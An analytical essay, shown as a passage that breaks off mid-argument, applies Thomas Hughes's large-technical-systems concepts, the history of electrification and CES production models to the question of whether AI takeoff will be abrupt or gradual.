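# Large technical systems theory and the abruptness of AI takeoff

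## Hughes's theory and the question of AI takeoff

Large technical systems theory is an approach in the history and sociology of technology. Scholars who use it study an electricity grid or a railway as a single network that includes the firms, laws, skills and money the machines need to run. The approach goes back to the American historian Thomas P. Hughes, who trained first as an engineer and then as a historian of European diplomacy, according to the memorials collected in the Society for the History of Technology's *Thomas P. Hughes*. The founding text is his *Networks of Power* (1983), a study of electrification in Western countries between 1880 and 1930. Hughes generalized its concepts in a 1987 essay, "The Evolution of Large Technological Systems".

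The most capable AI models also come out of a large network of chip factories, data centres, power supply, training data, research staff, investors and regulators. If that network develops as Hughes's systems did, the resemblance may bear on an old dispute about AI. Some researchers expect a sudden jump from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Others expect the transition to take years, with enough warning for people to respond.

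### Hughes's concepts

Hughes and the sociologist Renate Mayntz defined large technical systems in 1988 as "spatially extended and functionally integrated socio-technical networks". Such a system is a network of machines, firms, people, rules and money that works only as a whole. Hughes did not think engineering alone determined a system's shape. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), a summary of the 1983 book, stresses that more than one technical path was open at many points in electrification, and that finance, the press, engineering schools and local politics helped decide between them.

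Hughes divided the life of a system into phases. In the invention phase, inventors devise the system, and in the development phase they adapt it to conditions outside the workshop. The innovation phase brings it into commercial use. Growth, competition and consolidation follow. Technology transfer, the copying of a system into a new region, can happen alongside any of these phases. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting later added three phases for systems that have already matured, named in the title of their paper, *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*.

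**System builders** are the people or organisations that join technical, financial and political parts into one working system. Thomas Edison and Samuel Insull are the standard examples from electric power. In *American Genesis* (1989), Hughes described builders whose systems included mines, factories, banks and brokerage houses as well as machines. Builders often create new institutions too. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, Hughes (1991) recalled that the inventor Elmer Sperry, whose biography he had written, rarely found an established manufacturer willing to drop a product line it had invested in, so Sperry repeatedly had to create the company along with the device. System builders also tend to absorb whatever they depend on. Shields (2007), in *Theory and Practice in the Study of Technological Systems*, quotes Hughes's remark that systems over time "incorporate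 the environment into the system", which removes sources of uncertainty.

A **reverse salient** is a component that has fallen behind the rest and holds back the whole system. Hughes took the term from military history, where it means a stretch of an advancing front that has dropped back. He preferred it to "bottleneck" because a bottleneck suggests a rigid shape, while the parts of a growing system advance unevenly and the part that lags keeps changing. His clearest small example is Sperry's gyrocompass. Over the later nineteenth century, shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron ones and put electric motors and lights on board. Together these improvements filled ships with magnetic fields that disturbed the compass, and as guns gained range, a small error in the compass reading became a large error in aim. The compass had become a reverse salient because the rest of the ship had advanced.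 Sperry and several rivals worked on the problem with money from the naval arms race, and by the eve of the First World War they had a compass that was unaffected by magnetism.

Hughes distinguished a reverse salient, the part of a system that lags behind the rest, from a **critical problem**. Engineers make progress on a reverse salient by restating it as one or more critical problems precise enough to solve. Shields points out that Hughes was not always consistent about this, but the distinction is useful because people can agree for years that something lags without knowing what problem to work on. Hughes also distinguished conservative inventions, which repair a reverse salient and so preserve the existing system, from radical inventions, which start a new system. When nobody can repair a reverse salient within the existing system, a rival system may develop around the solution.

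**Load factor** is average output divided by maximum output over a period. A power station that could supply 100 megawatts but supplies 40 on average has a load factor of 40%. Because the owner has paid for all 100, a low load factor makes power expensive, so managers work hard to find customers for the idle hours. **Technological style** refers to differences between systems that do the same job. London had many small power stations while Chicago had a few large ones, and Hughes attributed the difference largely to local government.

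**Momentum** is a mature system's tendency to keep its direction because of the capital, skills and interests tied up in it. Hughes first used the idea in a 1969 article on the German chemical industry, which Shields retraces. During the First World War, the firm BASF built up plant and expertise in the Haber-Bosch process. Afterwards its chemists looked for new uses for what they had learned and settled on making petrol from coal. IG Farben, the combine that BASF had joined, built a plant at Leuna in 1926. By late 1929 it was producing 70,000 tons a year, less than the company had hoped, and then the Depression ruined the market. In December 1933 Farben signed a contract to supply the Nazi government. Hughes did not dismiss the charge that some executives conspired with the regime, but he offered another explanation, which was that the company had a huge plant and a staff devoted to it,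 and wanted above all to keep the plant running.

By 1983 Hughes was describing a large technical system's momentum with three terms borrowed from physics: mass (its machines and structures), velocity (its rate of growth) and direction (its goals). He denied that such systems become autonomous, and he named events that had broken or deflected them, including the Great Depression. In his account, society mostly shapes a young system, but the system shapes society more as it ages.

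Hughes's analogy with physical momentum is ambiguous in a way that matters a good deal for AI. He called momentum a conservative force that resists "abrupt changes in the line of development". In the same book he used the word for the inner drive that a system gains as its engineers solve one critical problem after another. A system that resists changes of direction may still be developing very fast, so momentum in Hughes's sense is good evidence that a system will keep its course but much weaker evidence about its speed.

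### What "abrupt" can mean

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. When people call takeoff abrupt, they may mean the capability of the models, the rate of progress, or the effects on society.

Capability changes abruptly when a new model lands well above the earlier trend. The size of this jump, called a discontinuity, is the number of years that progress at the earlier rate would have needed to produce it. If a score has been rising by 10 points a year and a new model comes out 15 points above the trend line, the discontinuity is a year and a half. The rate of progress can also change without a jump, as when gains that used to take a year begin to take six months. Effects on society also depend on who uses the models and for what. A laboratory that keeps a much stronger model to itself may change little outside the laboratory for a while,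 whereas steady improvement can bring sudden change to a trade when a model becomes cheaper than a person.

Two measures of capability show the first two kinds of change. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI. A single test, or benchmark, is a poor guide to long trends because weak models all score near 0% and strong ones all score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, addressed this by jointly fitting the scores of about 200 models on about 40 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. In simplified form, the expected score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. This makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met. The index is the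 continually updated public version of this method. In simulated data, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months, though they tested only the simple case of a single clean break in the trend. They also acknowledge that one number per model is an oversimplification, and that developers can tune models to do well on particular benchmarks.

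The other measure is the time horizon, used by the evaluation organisation METR. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, run a model on the same tasks, and find the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Horizons have tended to double repeatedly, so a steady trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale but curves upward ever more steeply on an ordinary one. Anyone who claims a break in the trend has to say which scale the trend was on. Neither measure records effects on society.

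### Yudkowsky and Christiano

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known defender of abrupt takeoff. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) he framed the issue as one of returns on cognitive reinvestment, in which an AI that can improve AI uses each gain to help make the next. Whether this process dies out or accelerates depends on how much further improvement each improvement yields. He often compares it to a nuclear pile, where adding uranium does little until each fission sets off, on average, more than one further fission, and past that point the reaction grows by itself. He also pointed to human evolution, in which a few million years of changes to an ape brain, with no known wholesale redesign, separated chimpanzees from a species that went to the Moon. He does not expect the economy to give much warning, because he thinks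 regulation and slow-moving industries could keep AI's effect on economic output small until very late.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, argued for gradual takeoff in the essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He made the testable prediction that world output will complete a doubling over four years before it first doubles within one year. His main argument is that before anyone builds an AI with an enormous impact, someone will build a slightly worse one with a slightly smaller impact. Many well-funded groups are looking for improvements, so they rarely leave large gains unexploited. The same reasoning applies to self-improvement, since AI that is mediocre at AI research should arrive before AI that is excellent at it. He answered the comparison with chimpanzees by arguing that evolution was not selecting them for the ability to build up technology, whereas AI developers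 constantly select for usefulness. He found no strong argument that a single missing insight would abruptly make AI far more capable.

A "gradual" takeoff would still be fast by ordinary standards. An economy that doubles in four years grows at around 19% a year, and Christiano's picture has AI transforming the world earlier than Yudkowsky's does, because weaker systems already have large effects. Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Christiano's test is about economic output, which is an effect on society, while Yudkowsky's argument is about capability inside a project. Both could be right about what they measure if deployment lagged far behind research. The substantive disagreement is close to a question about reverse salients: whether AI is likely to be held back by some part whose repair would change the performance of the whole, and whether many competing developers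 would have narrowed that gap before it could matter.

### AI as a large technical system

The innovation economists Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021) apply Hughes's concepts to AI at length in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes*. They dispute the common label "general purpose technology", which economists use for a single invention, such as the electric dynamo, that spreads into most of the economy. They thought AI had many uses but was not yet widely used. Their figures are now very old; one came from a US census survey in which fewer than 3% of firms reported using or testing machine learning in 2017. Their better argument, which does not depend on adoption, is that AI improves through joint changes in algorithms, computing hardware and data, each with its own markets, rules and pace, and that a concept made for a stand-alone invention leaves out the links between them.

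For system builders they named mainly the companies that produce AI, above all the large technology firms, along with regulators, industry consortia, non-profit laboratories and governments. They placed the system between the phases of innovation and growth, with power over it still fluid. Their reverse salients were:

- data, which was scarce in usable form and lacked clear rules of ownership and exchange;
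- people with AI skills, and managers able to run AI companies;
- computation, because the dominant chip designs did not suit the way modern AI works;
- software, where competing programming environments delayed agreement on a common design;
- algorithms, which were overspecialised, with a new solution for each task.

They saw the problems in hardware and algorithms as interdependent. Designing a chip for one specialised algorithm is expensive, and the algorithm may be obsolete before the chip has paid for itself, so hardware and algorithm developers each wait for the other field to settle.

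The last item on the list has since changed completely. General-purpose language models now handle tasks that required separate systems in 2021. The diagnosis was reasonable for its time, and what followed fits Hughes's pattern, in which a lagging part attracts effort until somebody repairs it. But this is only one case, and Vannuccini and Prytkova did not predict which repair would work or when.

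They also wrote that progress in AI was slower than people expected and "occurs in bursts". They reasoned that if a gain requires several domains to change together, and the domains move at different speeds, progress will alternate between stalls and jumps. This is plausible, but interdependence does not guarantee it. Where many small improvements arrive at unrelated times, their sum can look smooth. They offered no data on capability over time that would show the bursts or their size. Their charts plot accuracy against model size on two benchmarks, one for recognising images and one for drawing inferences from text, and show that each further gain in accuracy takes a larger increase in size. But accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so any such curve must flatten near the top, a defect that Ho and colleagues built their method to remove. On the claim that progress was slow, Ho and colleagues estimate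 that the compute needed to reach a given capability has been falling about sixfold every year.

The two versions of the work differ in tone on momentum. In 2021, Vannuccini and Prytkova described strong momentum that came largely from investment and publicity, and they thought it might fade in another "AI winter", one of the field's periodic slumps. The journal version, *Artificial Intelligence's new clothes* (Vannuccini and Prytkova, 2024), describes an industry that is "rapidly ossifying" together with its problems and imbalances of power. The later description is closer to what Hughes meant, because publicity alone does not commit anyone to a technology.

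### What would count as a match

Hughes's patterns are easy to find anywhere if one looks loosely enough. Every system has a slowest part, and a historian who knows the outcome can always name it. Shields notes that Hughes himself, in his 1987 remarks on nuclear power, blamed reverse salients without specifying them. A fair test of whether AI fits these patterns needs conditions that AI could fail to meet.

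| Pattern | Evidence for a match | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| System builders | A few organisations arrange finance, chips, power and rules along with the models, and their lead depends on having done so | Small teams reach the frontier by buying standard inputs on open markets |
| Reverse salients | People in the field name a lagging part in advance, effort moves to it, the whole improves after the repair, and a different part then sets the limit | More of one input readily makes up for a shortage of another, or nobody names the lag until after the repair |
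| Momentum | Plant, skills and interests keep the system on course when conditions change or a better alternative appears | Developers change methods, suppliers or goals quickly and at little cost |

The evidence against reverse salients depends on complementarity, the degree to which each input is useful only alongside the others. If better algorithms can always substitute for missing chips, no single part can hold back the rest for long. Rapid growth is not enough to establish momentum, since a boom can still collapse when investors lose interest.

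Even a perfect match would not by itself show that takeoff will be abrupt, or that it will be gradual. What counts is how much likelier the finding is under one view than under the other:

odds after the finding = odds before × P(finding if takeoff is abrupt) / P(finding if takeoff is gradual)

If someone starts with even odds between abrupt and gradual takeoff, a finding that is 90% likely under either one doesn't change those odds, no matter how closely it resembles something from Edison's time. But if the finding is 60% likely under abrupt takeoff and 20% likely under gradual takeoff, the odds become three to one in favor of abrupt takeoff.

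By this standard, the presence of system builders is weak evidence, since both views allow for large, well-funded developers. It does count somewhat against an older version of abrupt takeoff, in which a small project with one decisive insight outruns the rest of the world. Momentum is better evidence of whether anyone can redirect AI than of how fast it will advance, except where it rests on facilities that take years to build. Reverse salients are the most informative of the three. Christiano would expect many small lags, each repaired soon after it appears. One part lagging far behind the others is closer to Yudkowsky's picture, particularly if the repair can be copied quickly across the system and the next limit is far off.

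## Electrification from 1880 to 1930

### Edison's design

Thomas Edison, popularly credited with the light bulb, said he had set out to produce apparatus and methods "each adapted for use with every other, and all forming a comprehensive system". Hughes quoted the remark in 1983, and Political Capitalism's *Edison to Enron* reprints it. Edison had to compete with gas, which already lit the offices and homes he wanted as customers. In a *Technical Note* of February 1880, Francis Upton, the mathematician on his staff, worked out the cost of lighting 10,000 electric lamps from one central station. Each lamp had to give as much light as sixteen candles to replace a gas jet burning five cubic feet an hour. The price of gas therefore limited what Edison could charge, and so what he could spend on generators and wire.

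Edison wanted a high-resistance filament for his lamp, although low-resistance ones were easier to make, because it would reduce the copper needed for wiring in the street. A high-resistance filament gives the same amount of light from a smaller current at a higher voltage, and a smaller current can be carried by thinner wires.

Finance was part of the design too. Edison Electric Light Co's *Cost Estimate* of January 1882 projected that a station serving one square mile with 33,000 small lamps would cost $434,500 to build and $97,300 a year to run, and would take in $445,500 a year. The implied yearly profit, about 80% of the capital, looks like a figure meant for investors. The first permanent station opened on Pearl Street in lower Manhattan in September 1882. It cost more than half a million dollars, including interest, administration and patent fees, and the company charged customers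 nothing for current until early 1883. The copper network under the streets was the most expensive part of the project, according to ETHW's *Edison and Pearl Street*.

### Why distance was the problem

The cost of that copper depends on how far the current has to travel. Suppose a station delivers power P at voltage V through a pair of wires, each of length L and cross-section A. The current is I = P/V. If ρ is the resistivity of copper, the pair has a resistance of 2ρL/A, and it turns I² times that resistance into heat. Dividing the heat by P gives the fraction lost:

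f = 2ρLP / (V²A)

Rearranged for the cross-section, this becomes:

A = 2ρLP / (fV²)

For a fixed power and fractional loss, the wire's cross-section is proportional to its length divided by the square of the voltage. Doubling the voltage therefore cuts the copper needed to a quarter, while doubling the distance quadruples it, because each wire must have twice the cross-section as well as twice the length.

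As an example, take 100 kilowatts, enough for 2,000 lamps of 50 watts, with a loss equal to 10% of the power delivered.

| Voltage | Distance | Cross-section of each wire | Copper in the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1 km | 28 cm² | 50 tonnes |
| 110 | 2 km | 56 cm² | 201 tonnes |
| 220 | 1 km | 7 cm² | 13 tonnes |
| 2,300 | 1 km | 0.06 cm² | 0.1 tonnes |
| 2,300 | 5 km | 0.3 cm² | 3 tonnes |

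Edison made two repairs within his own system. The first concerned the voltage at the lamps. If lamps are connected along a main running from the station, the near ones burn brighter than the far ones unless the main is thick enough to keep the voltage almost constant along its length. In August 1880 Edison applied for a patent on separate "feeders", cables with no lamps attached, which carried current to the middle of a small local network. The voltage could fall a good deal in a feeder because the station could raise its own voltage to compensate. Only the short local mains needed an almost constant voltage. The biography *Thomas Alva Edison* puts the saving at seven-eighths of the cost of the main conductors. This is about what the formula would suggest, since the copper needed varies inversely with the loss an engineer will accept, and a comment filed with Leonard's *Cost Estimate* of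 1889 treats drops of 10% and 1% as normal practice.

His other solution was a three-wire network. Two 110-volt generators in series put 220 volts across the outer wires, and each lamp was connected between an outer wire and the middle one, so it still received 110 volts. Each wire needed only a quarter of the former cross-section, so the three wires together used three-eighths as much copper as the original two.

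These were large savings, but they did not remove the limit. *The electric city* (Platt, 1991), a history of power in Chicago, reports the costs of the Edison company there. Its first nineteen miles of underground conductors cost $197,100, more than the station building ($113,900) and its eight generators ($49,500) combined. About a quarter of the electricity was lost between the generators and the customers' meters. Extending the lines more than about a mile and a half from the station was unprofitable. When the rich households of Prairie Avenue, just out of range, petitioned for service, the company had to build a separate station for them in 1891. Because the company needed a new station every few miles, growth did not make its electricity cheaper to supply, and each new district was likely to be less lucrative than the last.

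### Alternating current and the converter

A higher voltage was the obvious answer, but direct current reaches the lamp at roughly the voltage at which it leaves the generator, and a voltage high enough for efficient transmission was too dangerous to bring into a house. Alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second, solved this problem because transformers could change its voltage. In a transformer, a changing current in one coil of wire induces a current in a second coil, and the ratio of turns between the coils sets the ratio of the voltages. A steady current induces nothing, so transformers do not work with direct current. With alternating current, a station could send power out at thousands of volts, and a transformer near the customer could lower the voltage.

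George Westinghouse's company sold alternating-current systems from 1886. The dispute with Edison's side that followed, often called the battle of the systems, was less one-sided than the copper figures suggest. Early alternating current could run incandescent lamps but had no practical motor and no streetlamp, and it had real disadvantages in safety, as *Thomas Edison, The Battle of the Systems* acknowledges. It suited thinly settled suburbs, where wire was the main expense. Direct current was a reasonable choice for a dense business district with elevators and fans to drive.

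Neither alternating nor direct current won outright. At the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, Westinghouse used the recently invented rotary converter to turn alternating current into direct current for an elevated railway. In August 1897 Chicago Edison began sending power at 2,300 volts from its main station to the station built for the Prairie Avenue district, where a converter fed it into the existing direct-current mains. Two years later the company opened a substation with no generators. Alternating current had begun as a rival system, the kind of invention that Hughes called radical. With the converter, it became a way to repair the old system, so the owners of direct-current mains and motors did not have to scrap them.

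### Insull and the cost of idle plant

Samuel Insull came from England in 1881 to be Edison's secretary. In 1892 he took over Chicago Edison, then a small company, and borrowed $250,000 from the merchant Marshall Field to buy its stock. The city inspector's report for that year lists 18 central stations and 498 private plants serving single buildings or blocks. Political Capitalism notes that counts of the electric companies differ. Hughes counted just over 20, Insull remembered perhaps 30, and a later biographer gives 45.

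Insull began by consolidating. He secured exclusive local rights to General Electric's equipment, which made a rival's city franchise nearly worthless. He bought the largest competitor for $2.2 million, a million more than its physical property was worth. A new station on the river, with bigger engines and plenty of cold water for condensing steam, cut the coal needed for a kilowatt-hour from 10–14 pounds to 3–5.

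Electricity prices barely changed. According to Platt, electricity remained a luxury through the mid-1890s, and even comfortable families used it to light the parlour for guests and used gas in the rest of the house. Insull later admitted that nobody in the business had understood its economics.

The main reason was that electricity, unlike gas, could not be stored cheaply. A gas company could make gas all day and sell it in the evening. An electric company needed enough generators for the darkest hour of a December afternoon, and paid interest on them during all the hours when they stood idle. The cost of a kilowatt-hour is therefore

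annual fixed charges / (8,760 × capacity × load factor) + running cost,

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. Take a station of 1,000 kilowatts with fixed charges of $60,000 a year and a running cost of 1.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. At a load factor of 20%, it sells 1.75 million kilowatt-hours at a cost of 4.9 cents each. About 70% of that is fixed charges, which is close to the share Platt reports for interest in the company's expenses. At 40% the cost falls to 3.2 cents, and at 60% to 2.6 cents. The generators and the price of coal are the same in each case. The first step saves far more than the second, so a manager with a badly used station has the most to gain.

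Insull changed his mind because of a meter invented by Arthur Wright, who ran the municipal power station in Brighton, England. It recorded a customer's highest demand as well as total use. Insull came across it in 1894, tested it in Chicago from September 1897 and based a new tariff on it in 1898. Customers paid a high rate for a first block of electricity, sized according to their peak demand, and a lower rate for the rest. If the rates were 20 cents per kilowatt-hour for the first 30 hours' use of the peak each month and 10 cents after that, a customer who drew one kilowatt for an hour a day would pay $6 for 30 kilowatt-hours, or 20 cents each. A customer who drew one kilowatt for five hours a day would pay $18 for 150, or 12 cents each. Both require the same amount of generating plant, but the second uses it five times as much. The average household's rate in Chicago fell at once from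 19.5 cents to 13.33.

Insull then looked for customers who would use power at other hours. From 1902 he signed up the street railways, which had a morning peak as well as an evening one, at very low rates. By 1909 they were taking almost twice as much electricity as all his other customers together. In *The System Must Be First*, a chapter of *American Genesis*, Hughes adds that chemical works ran through the night and that salesmen promoted irons, fans and vacuum cleaners. He thought that the search for customers with different hours was a major and neglected reason why technological systems expand, and that critics who saw only greed had missed it. The steam turbines that Insull introduced in the early 1900s also led him to expand, because they produced more power than one district could absorb. He needed a wider franchise, and he came to favour regulation by the state over regulation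 by the city.

By the mid-1920s, companies under Insull's control supplied about an eighth of the electricity and gas used in the United States. He borrowed heavily against the stock of his holding companies to fend off a corporate raider, and the Depression destroyed the stock's value. One of the largest holding companies went into receivership in April 1932, and Insull resigned from all of his posts. Juries later acquitted him of fraud. Every operating utility he had managed survived. This is fairly good evidence for momentum in Hughes's sense, since the plant and its customers outlasted the failure of the financial structure built on them.

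### Chicago, London and Berlin

Chicago, Berlin and London had access to much the same equipment. In Chicago, Insull sold to everyone at low prices and a small profit per unit. Berlin's utility concentrated on large industry and transport and took little interest in poorer households. London's many companies sold expensive light to hotels, public buildings and the rich. Hughes summed up the contrast in the chapter titles of *Networks of Power*: "The Dominance of Technology" for Chicago, "The Coordination of Technology and Politics" for Berlin and "The Primacy of Politics" for London.

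London is the clearest case of politics, rather than technology, delaying electrification. In *Managing Change*, Hughes describes how the English consulting engineer Charles Merz sought powers from Parliament in 1904 and 1905 to build a unified electricity supply for the capital. The parishes and other local authorities, some with boundaries dating from the Middle Ages, stood to lose control of supply within their borders, and some had invested in small plants of their own. Their representatives blocked the scheme. Meanwhile, Merz used the same skills and equipment to help make the industrial region around Newcastle one of the best supplied in the western world, so it is hard to blame London's lag on the technology.

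During the First World War, Merz began to present his case as a matter of national survival. Parliament passed an act in 1919, but the act lacked the powers needed to force companies to connect. In the mid-1920s, a government committee reported that Britain used less electricity per person than Shanghai. In 1926, some 22 years after Merz's first attempt in London, Parliament passed the act that created a national grid.

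The label for Chicago is less convincing, because politics mattered there too, although it happened to favour the large system. In Platt's history, Insull's position depended on exclusive patent licences and a fifty-year franchise. He bought the franchise from city politicians, who had created it in the hope of extorting a far higher price from him.

### What was abrupt and what took decades

The inventions came suddenly. Edison's Pearl Street power station opened within three years of his first practical lamp. Oskar von Miller, a German engineer, organised public demonstrations of high-voltage transmission in Munich in 1882 and Frankfurt in 1891. Individual components could also improve greatly. Going from 110 to 2,300 volts reduces the copper needed for a given load and distance by a factor of more than 400.

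There was no change of that size in the quantity of electricity sold. According to Platt's figures, Chicago Edison's sales grew from 0.77 million kilowatt-hours in 1889 to 14.3 million in 1898, an average of about 38% a year. Sales rose 63% in 1892, before the company had a converter or the new tariff, and hardly at all in the depression year of 1894. They rose about 13% in 1897 and 30% in 1898, which was the first full year with a converter and the first year of the new tariff. At the 1897 growth rate, sales would have taken about a year longer to reach their 1898 level, but growth in 1898 was still slightly below the average since 1889. Over roughly the next decade, electricity use in the city as a whole grew more than twentyfold, or about 35% a year.

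The likely reason is that better transmission was of little use on its own. The company also needed converters, large stations, the right to run wires across the city, and customers who would use power when demand was low. These arrived at different times over about fifteen years, so no single year shows the full effect of any one of them. The sharpest price change, the cut of nearly a third for households in 1898, came more from a new billing method than from better generation. Over the following decade, rates fell by less than another quarter.

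Factories took longer still. The economic historian Paul David studied this delay in a 1990 paper, "The Dynamo and the Computer". In 1900, two decades after the arrival of electric light, an observer would have seen little sign that electricity was making business more efficient, according to History News Network's account of David's argument. The reason was how factories used power. In a steam-driven factory, one big engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. To limit the shafts' length, owners stacked the work on several floors around the engine. The first electric motors either replaced the engine or turned one section of shafting for a group of machines, known as group drive. This saved some fuel but left the building unchanged.

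The larger gain came from unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor. Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with the machines arranged in the order of the work, and a manager could change one department without stopping the rest. Owners usually had to build a new factory to get this benefit. David's main point, which *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes, is that scrapping a factory that still worked was unprofitable.

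David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe what happened when owners did build. Electricity's share of the power used in American manufacturing rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Total factor productivity, which rises when output grows faster than the labour and capital used to produce it, had grown less than 1% a year in manufacturing for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, a total rise of 76% that would have taken more than half a century at the earlier rate. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups.

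Other changes besides electric motors contributed to the gains in production. David and Wright point out that the First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and that industrial wages rose 50 to 70% relative to other prices, which gave employers a strong reason to reorganise work and keep experienced staff. Power from central stations also became much cheaper in real terms after about 1914. Electrification still seems to have been one cause, because factories needed less capital per unit of output during the 1920s, and the fall was larger in industries that had electrified more. The effects on production therefore arrived late but fairly quickly, once cheap power, expensive labour and a building boom coincided.

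### Criticisms of Hughes

A common objection is that Hughes chose successes to study. Sovacool and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to the theory, concede that it may overstate the orderly assembly of systems from above and understate conflict and failure. Chicago shows how choosing successes could mislead. Between 1892 and 1898 Insull's company bought fifteen downtown businesses and plants and scrapped most of their equipment. The previous owners had also raised money, strung wires and struggled with the cost of copper. A historian who starts from the surviving firm will find a gifted system builder at its head, but cannot tell how many equally gifted people ran the others.

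Hughes's defenders can fairly reply that he studied at length London's failure to consolidate, and that comparing cities with the same technology gave him a rough control. But London did get electricity, later and at a higher price, so the comparison explains differences among systems that grew and leaves out those that never did. A sample that included failed systems would be hard to draw, because Sovacool and colleagues report that scholars have no agreed definition of a large technical system, and without one nobody can list the failures.

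The charge that historians name reverse salients only in hindsight does not hold for the short reach of direct current. Edison's staff were worrying about the copper in 1880, and Chicago Edison's managers were paying for extra stations because of the short reach before they had the remedy. The charge is stronger for the low load factor. In the early 1890s the industry thought it needed larger generators and fewer competitors. Insull obtained both, found that prices hardly moved, and identified the real obstacle only after he had seen the device that helped remove it. A forecaster who asked the industry's leaders in 1892 what was holding it back would have learned about the short reach of direct current but not the low load factor, which was at least as important.

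Some later researchers have tried to make the idea more rigorous by measuring it. In a 2008 study of the personal computer, Dedehayir and Mäkinen defined the size of a reverse salient as the performance gap between the lagging component and the most advanced one, and tracked that gap over time. With this measure, researchers can at least check a claimed reverse salient before the outcome is known. But the two components need a common scale, which is easier to find in a computer than in a system whose lagging part may be an institution such as a parish council. Closing a wide gap may also do little good, since the system may have no use for the extra performance. Vannuccini and Prytkova cite the theory's testable measures as one reason to use it to study AI. So far that promise is mostly unfulfilled, and most other applications, from missile gyroscopes to music copyright in Japan and Korea,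 remain case studies.

The last criticism is that Hughes said much more about how systems grow than about how they age. Sovacool and colleagues support their three later phases with cases. In France, railways carried more than 70% of goods moved by land in the 1920s and less than 40% by the 1970s, as lorries took over. British coal production fell from 44 million tons in 1995 to 9 million in 2015. Managers of a threatened system sometimes avoid decline by absorbing the rival technology and using it to renew the old system, as the Edison company in Chicago did with alternating current.

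Use of American electric streetcars grew until about 1920, although unlicensed taxis had already begun to take their passengers. Some streetcar companies eventually lost as much as half their riders. Streetcars had been the main source of demand for Insull's electricity in 1909, but the power companies survived their decline because they had by then found other customers for the same generators.

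## How repairing one lagging part can cause a jump

Economists who study automation have a simple mathematical version of nearly the same idea as Hughes's verbal description of reverse salients. It helps show when repairing a lagging part should produce a sudden jump in output.

### The weakest part and the average

Suppose a system has three components, scored on a common scale at 10, 9 and 2, and its output equals the score of the weakest. Output is then 2. Raising the weakest component to 9 would raise output to 9, which is 4.5 times as much. Raising the strongest from 10 to 100 instead would leave output at 2. Economists call this fixed-proportions or Leontief production. For example, a car factory with plenty of engines but no wheels can't finish any cars, and more engines wouldn't help.

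Most systems are less rigid, because strength in one part can partly make up for weakness in another. A simple way to represent this is the geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product. By this measure, the repair raises output from 5.6 to 9.3, a factor of about 1.65.

One formula, called constant elasticity of substitution, covers both cases:

Y = [(x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ + x₃^ρ) / 3]^(1/ρ)

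Here Y is output and the x's are the components. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) uses a version with two equally weighted parts to describe a job with two tasks. The number ρ sets how easily the parts can replace one another. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. As σ approaches zero, output approaches the value of the weakest component. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the geometric mean, and with perfect substitution it becomes the ordinary average.

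| Elasticity σ | Output before repair | Output after repair | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (weakest part) | 2.0 | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 9.3 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.2 | 9.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 (geometric mean) | 5.6 | 9.3 | 1.65 |
| Infinite (ordinary average) | 7.0 | 9.3 | 1.3 |

The formula also shows why effort goes to the lagging part. A 1% improvement in component i raises output by x_i^ρ / (x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ + x₃^ρ) per cent. At an elasticity of 0.5, this is 0.70% for the component at 2 and 0.14% for the component at 10. After the repair, a 1% improvement in any of the three raises output by about a third of a per cent.

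When the elasticity is below one, and only then, a scarce part limits output no matter how good the others become. At an elasticity of 0.5, for example, if the weak part stays at 2, output can't exceed 6 however much the other two improve. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such parts "weak links". Their formula adds the terms, whereas the version above averages them. This makes output lower than even the weakest part, but a repair multiplies output by the same factor in both versions.

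A system that gains 4.5 times from repairing a part also loses as much if the part breaks again. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links may for this reason delay the benefits of AI while bringing the risks forward. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering could help someone attack the financial system, even though it could not transform the economy.

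Real elasticities are hard to estimate. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labour. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports either 2.58 or about zero for researchers and computing power at AI firms, depending on the specification. The elasticity also depends on how broadly the system is defined. In the model in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), every firm needs its inputs in fixed proportions, but the economy as a whole behaves as if some substitution were possible, with an elasticity still below one. The same repair could therefore cause a large jump for one firm and a smaller one for the economy.

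### Three conditions for a jump

One of the three conditions for a jump, given in the table, is that the parts cannot easily replace one another. The other two concern how quickly the lagging part is repaired and the state of the remaining parts.

Repairing a lagging part causes a jump in output only if the repair is sudden. Suppose a system's output equals the performance of its weakest part, which has been improving by a quarter of a point a year. If engineers raise it from 2 to 9 within a single year, they deliver 28 years of progress in one, a discontinuity of 27 years. If they instead raise it by one point a year for seven years, output grows four times as fast as before, but gradually. The first year ends three years ahead of the old trend, and observers will soon treat the faster rate as the new trend.

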